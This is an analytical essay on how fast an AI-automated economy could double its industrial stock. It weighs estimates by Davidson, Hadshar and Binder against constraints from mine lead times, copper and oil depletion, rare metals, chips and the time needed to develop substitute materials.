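The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that it could double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods compares factories' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the article prints "billion", evidently by mistake). If all that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robot labour, and that better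 management by AI could shorten the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of a year or less.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can use existing factories. Doubling the number of robots means building new factories quickly, which costs much more, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

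Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note, and it isn't entirely consistent. In the main text they estimate a doubling time of about a year, but in the appendix they conclude that early doublings would probably take a few years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, so a similar pace is plausible for a single product. Doubling all of industry that fast would be harder because suppliers would have to double too, whereas makers of solar panels could buy steel and glass from industries that were growing slowly.

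### Would the mines open in time?

Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials will not hold back the expansion, because people have always overcome shortages through efficiency, substitution and better mining. In an online exchange with Davidson, a critic objected that mines open too slowly. Exploring a deposit and showing it is worth mining usually takes more than a decade. Planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and building the mine and starting production take 2.6 years.

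Davidson replied that the estimate already covers the cost of materials, and that rising prices and innovation would probably offset each other as they had in the past. He saw no reason to assume that prices would outpace innovation this time. The critic answered that existing methods could extract metal from deposits that used to be unprofitable, but that opening those deposits would take much longer than a robot factory takes to double, so the objection did not depend on innovation failing.

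History supports Davidson over long periods. Arndt and Philibert (2025) report that copper reserves and resources have kept growing, and that better technology has let miners work poorer ore without using much more energy. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online account of research on the Industrial Revolution, reports that population, wages and capital grew quickly from 1750. This growth should have made land very expensive, but rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal replaced fuels that had to be grown.

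Those adjustments had decades to work, though, and copper miners are struggling to keep up with much slower growth than Davidson expects. The University of Michigan reports that the geologist Adam Simon found miners do not produce copper quickly enough for the switch to clean energy. According to the trade publication Fastmarkets, Kathleen Quirk of the copper producer Freeport-McMoRan says scarcity is leading companies to buy existing supply rather than build new mines.

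Davidson also asked how much of the delay was red tape, and how much faster robots could build a mine with ten times the money. He argued that even if every mine took three years, the economy could double every year, as long as each three-year round of building increased mining capacity eightfold.

The arithmetic is right, but to keep up with annual doubling, companies would always need to be building about seven times as much mining capacity as they had in operation. They could not keep up at the start, because only mines begun before the boom could open in its first three years.

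### Binder's calculation

Whether companies could build so many mines depends on how much of industry's equipment mining needs. Davidson and Hadshar's figures cover only manufacturing, so they can't be used to estimate this. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

A hypothetical economy makes only machines, out of its own steel. To make one machine a year, it needs 1 machine in the workshop, 0.4 in the steel mill and 0.1 in the iron mine, or 1.5 altogether. With 150 machines, it can make 100 a year. If 15 wear out in that year, its stock grows by 85, or 57 percent. Growing continuously at that rate, the stock doubles in about 15 months.

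If the ore becomes so poor that the mine needs twice as many machines, the economy needs 1.6 machines to make one machine a year, and it doubles in about 16 months. Growth barely slows because the mine was a small part of the economy.

Binder did this calculation for 398 American industries, using 2017 data, and added the robots and data centres that would replace workers. He assumed that every industry keeps its present methods apart from automation. The table shows the maximum growth rate if people reinvest all output, with each row adding another cost.

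| Costs included | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment only | 0.85 a year | 1.38 a year |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| *Doubling time with all these costs* | 14 months | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that the economy would double about every 20 months if people consumed half of its output. Tables for most other rich countries give similar results.

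Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points. But that was a five-year forecast for a familiar economy, whereas in Binder's fastest-growing economy machinery rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 percent to almost 7 percent.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder calculates how fast known methods could multiply without estimating whether people would use them that way.

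### Poorer ore and scarcer oil

Binder's economy needs little invention because it mostly makes more of what industry already makes, and steel is its main metal. Iron ore reserves would last about 76 years at the present rate of mining, and the richest ore contains only about twice as much iron as the poorest. Other metals would become harder to mine. The table shows how much more mining equipment each ton would need in a larger economy than it does today.

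| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Copper is probably the most important constraint. Ore now averages about 0.5 percent copper, and if that halves, a mine must process twice as much rock per ton of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy would mean mining about as much again, some 800 million tons. Binder estimates that the ore grade would then fall to about 0.37 percent, and to 0.15 percent in an economy ten times as large. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms distinct grains that a mill can separate, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

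Arndt and Philibert's claim about energy may also be too optimistic. Binder cites a study of Chilean copper mines, where the ore grade fell 25 percent and energy use rose 46 percent between 2003 and 2013. Some of the increase in energy use may reflect higher output.

Engineers could use less copper without inventing anything, because aluminium already works in most electrical equipment. Most overhead power lines are already made of it. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current but weighs half as much, so replacing a ton of copper wire would take about half a ton of aluminium. Smelting that aluminium takes 7 or 8 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a copper shortage would partly turn into extra demand for power.

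Graedel and colleagues rated copper's substitutes less favorably, but they were rating performance, and a motor made with a substitute can be bulkier and still be good enough. It may not fit in an old machine, but a new factory can be designed with room for it.

Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, Binder's economy would take only about a week longer to double. He estimates the total loss from poorer mineral ores at about 0.02 a year, which adds eight days to the doubling time.

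The same results support Davidson's argument about slow mines. Binder's economy doubles every ten and a half months before he allows for depletion and construction delays, so equipment that sits in an unfinished mine for three years could otherwise have multiplied about tenfold. A three-year wait therefore slows growth about as much as needing ten times the equipment would. That would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 13 months, if Binder's separate results for metals and other non-fuel minerals are added together. Growth would be slower, but it would continue once enough mines were under construction.

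Oil is a more serious constraint. People have extracted about 1,572 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building an economy twice the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and building one five times the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Oil shale might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion, which would barely be enough. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large as it is now, and coal much longer, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate.

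Replacing fossil fuels requires more equipment for each unit of energy. These results leave out construction delays:

| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, no depletion | 0.79 a year | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power at expected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

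The solar figure is probably too optimistic for a grid that relies on solar alone, because four hours of storage won't run a factory through the night. Binder's headline doubling time of 14 months allows only for mining and fuel extraction needing twice the capital, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 before delays. An economy that gave up fossil fuels entirely would grow more slowly, and Binder expects it to double in closer to two years than one at today's costs.

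### Where a new substitute might be needed

Some minor metals would be much harder to supply than copper.

- **Dysprosium** occurs together with other rare earths, so getting enough of it for magnets could mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other material, much of which nobody would want. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy.
- **Iridium** goes into one type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen. This type needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt, and the world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts. Alkaline electrolysers need none.
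- **Other platinum metals** come mainly from three deposits, in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Binder expects severe shortages for particular uses once the economy is about five times as large.

Engineers already have ways around the first two shortages, including motors without magnets, but they might have to invent a replacement that works as well as the original.

New technology can also create new shortages, as the cobalt-free magnet did with rare earths. In the fourth part of the series, Binder sketches a lightweight solar power system that could generate as much energy within days or weeks as it took to build. To supply 100 terawatts, five to six times what the world uses now, the system would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost. Binder thinks that solar cells without caesium should be possible, but somebody would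 have to develop them.

Binder's method can miss problems like these because it measures materials by what they cost. The yttrium market, for example, is far too small to show up in an economy's growth rate, yet the recent shortage stopped some production. If a metal is essential and the mines to supply it have not been built, spending more on it may not help for several years.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a related argument about work. They expect "weak links", tasks that hold back the rest of production, to limit any growth explosion. Their model concerns tasks rather than metals, but the reasoning applies to any input that is hard to replace.

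### Could chips hold everything back?

Several readers of Binder's work worried more about computer chips than about metals. Chipmaking is the most precise manufacturing process, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an online essay, points out that only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs about $300 million. Chipmakers also have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out why some chips fail, however capable their AI is.

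Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long waits by building more chip factories. He had not investigated chips in detail, and he accepted that if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, this could slow growth a lot.

His figures show that expensive computing would slow growth. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he expects, the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18. In the later essay, however, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference. Chips are also a small expense with no substitute, so the objection about yttrium applies to them too. One reader suggested that only production of the most advanced chips would be hard to expand. If so, manufacturers could use older chips for some jobs, as they have used other known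 substitutes.

### How long would thrift and stocks last?

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the supply of a metal cannot grow, while the need for it grows with the economy at rate g. Through thrift and stocks, people make each ton go S times as far. They then run short after

ln(S)/g years

because that is how long the economy takes to grow by a factor of S.

Suppose S is 4. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, the metal lasts 46 years. In one that doubles every year, it lasts two years, because two doublings make four. If a substitute takes five years to develop and bring into use, it is ready 41 years early in the slow economy and three years late in the fast one. Even a substitute that took 42 years, as taconite did, would be ready in time in the slow economy.

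The table changes one assumption at a time for the fast economy. If supply also grows, at rate h, the metal lasts ln(S)/(g − h) years.

| Change | The metal lasts | The substitute takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years late |
| Each ton goes ten times as far | 3.3 years | 5 years | 1.7 years late |
| The economy doubles every two years | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year late |
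| Supply doubles every two years | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year late |
| Supply doubles every 18 months | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year early |
| AI speeds up research, construction and adoption | 2 years | 2.9 years | 0.9 years late |
| Research begins three years before the boom | 2 years | 2 more years | Just in time |

Growth in supply makes the most difference, but doubling it every 18 months would be extraordinary. World copper output has doubled about every 23 years since 1900. BASF's ammonia output grew faster than an 18-month doubling during the First World War, but the company did not have to open a new mine for each plant.

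Counting stocks as part of S overstates their usefulness, because stocks run out. Suppose a stockpile holds a year's worth of metal at current rates of use, and is used only to fill the gap between growing demand and flat supply. It would last almost eight years if demand grew 3 percent a year, but only about 17 months if demand doubled every year.

However, the expansion would start below full speed. In the second part of the series, Binder models how today's American economy, which makes too few machines, could shift to the fastest-growing mix of output. If people reinvest half of all output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With S at 4, a metal whose use grew at the same rate as energy output would last 6.6 years, so a substitute that takes five years would arrive in time. But output of machinery and primary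 metals grows much faster at first, doubling within months if there are no construction delays, so the ores they depend on could run short long before energy output has doubled.

A late substitute would not end the expansion. If only a few products needed the metal, their makers would have to stop growing for a few years while the rest of the economy kept growing. If almost everything needed it, the whole expansion would have to pause.

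### Years or doublings?

The illustration assumes that the substitute takes five years to develop however fast the economy is growing. Perhaps it instead arrives after the economy has grown by a certain amount. At 3 percent growth, an economy doubles every 23 years, so five years is about a fifth of a doubling. If developing the substitute always took a fifth of a doubling, it would take less than three months in an economy that doubled every year. Using the metal four times as efficiently lets an economy double twice without using more of it, so the substitute would arrive in time at any growth rate.

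The case for counting in doublings is that people learn by making things. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates were 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals, and about 3 for the economy as a whole, although some measure research spending rather than production. An economy twice the size can also support twice as many laboratories, pilot plants and engineers. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings. BASF's experience also fits this view, because its second ammonia plant took less than half as long to build as its first.

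The argument for expecting a delay of years is that some steps take the same time in an economy of any size. In the third part of the series, Binder lists several that he thinks robots could not eliminate: concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, catalysts need conditioning, and new chip factories need time to reduce their defects. Tesla's Shanghai factory, one of the fastest-built large factories, took 168 days, so it is hard to believe that an entire substitute could be ready in three months.

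Fixed delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Binder shows this with a simple economy in which all new equipment takes τ years to come into use. If it would grow at rate r without the delay, its actual growth rate λ satisfies

λ = r × e^(−λτ)

With r at 0.8 and a three-year delay, the economy grows at a rate of only 0.31 a year. Making its equipment twice as productive raises that rate to 0.43. Without the delay, the same improvement would double the growth rate.

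Synthetic rubber is a good historical test of whether learning depends only on how many times output doubles. American output of GR-S doubled almost twelve times between 1941 and 1945, but chemists took about another decade to find a rubber that stayed cool in heavy truck tyres, partly because research contracts were badly designed. If only doublings mattered, they should have found one much sooner.

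Faster growth would probably shorten some steps in replacing a scarce material but not others. More laboratories can test more candidates, and an industry that is already building new factories can switch materials sooner, but a durability test would take just as long. Binder estimates that older production methods and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could cut the economy's doubling time to between four and eight months, but he did not recalculate depletion for that case. With a six-month doubling time, using a metal four times as efficiently would offset only one year of growth, less time than many durability tests and pilot plants need.

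Suppose a substitute needs two years of tests and construction that nobody can shorten, plus the time the economy takes to double once for everything else. If the economy doubles every three years, the substitute takes five years and the fourfold saving lasts six. If it doubles every year, the substitute takes three years and the saving lasts two. The two periods are equal when the economy doubles every two years, so scarcity of this metal would slow growth only if the economy was doubling faster than that.
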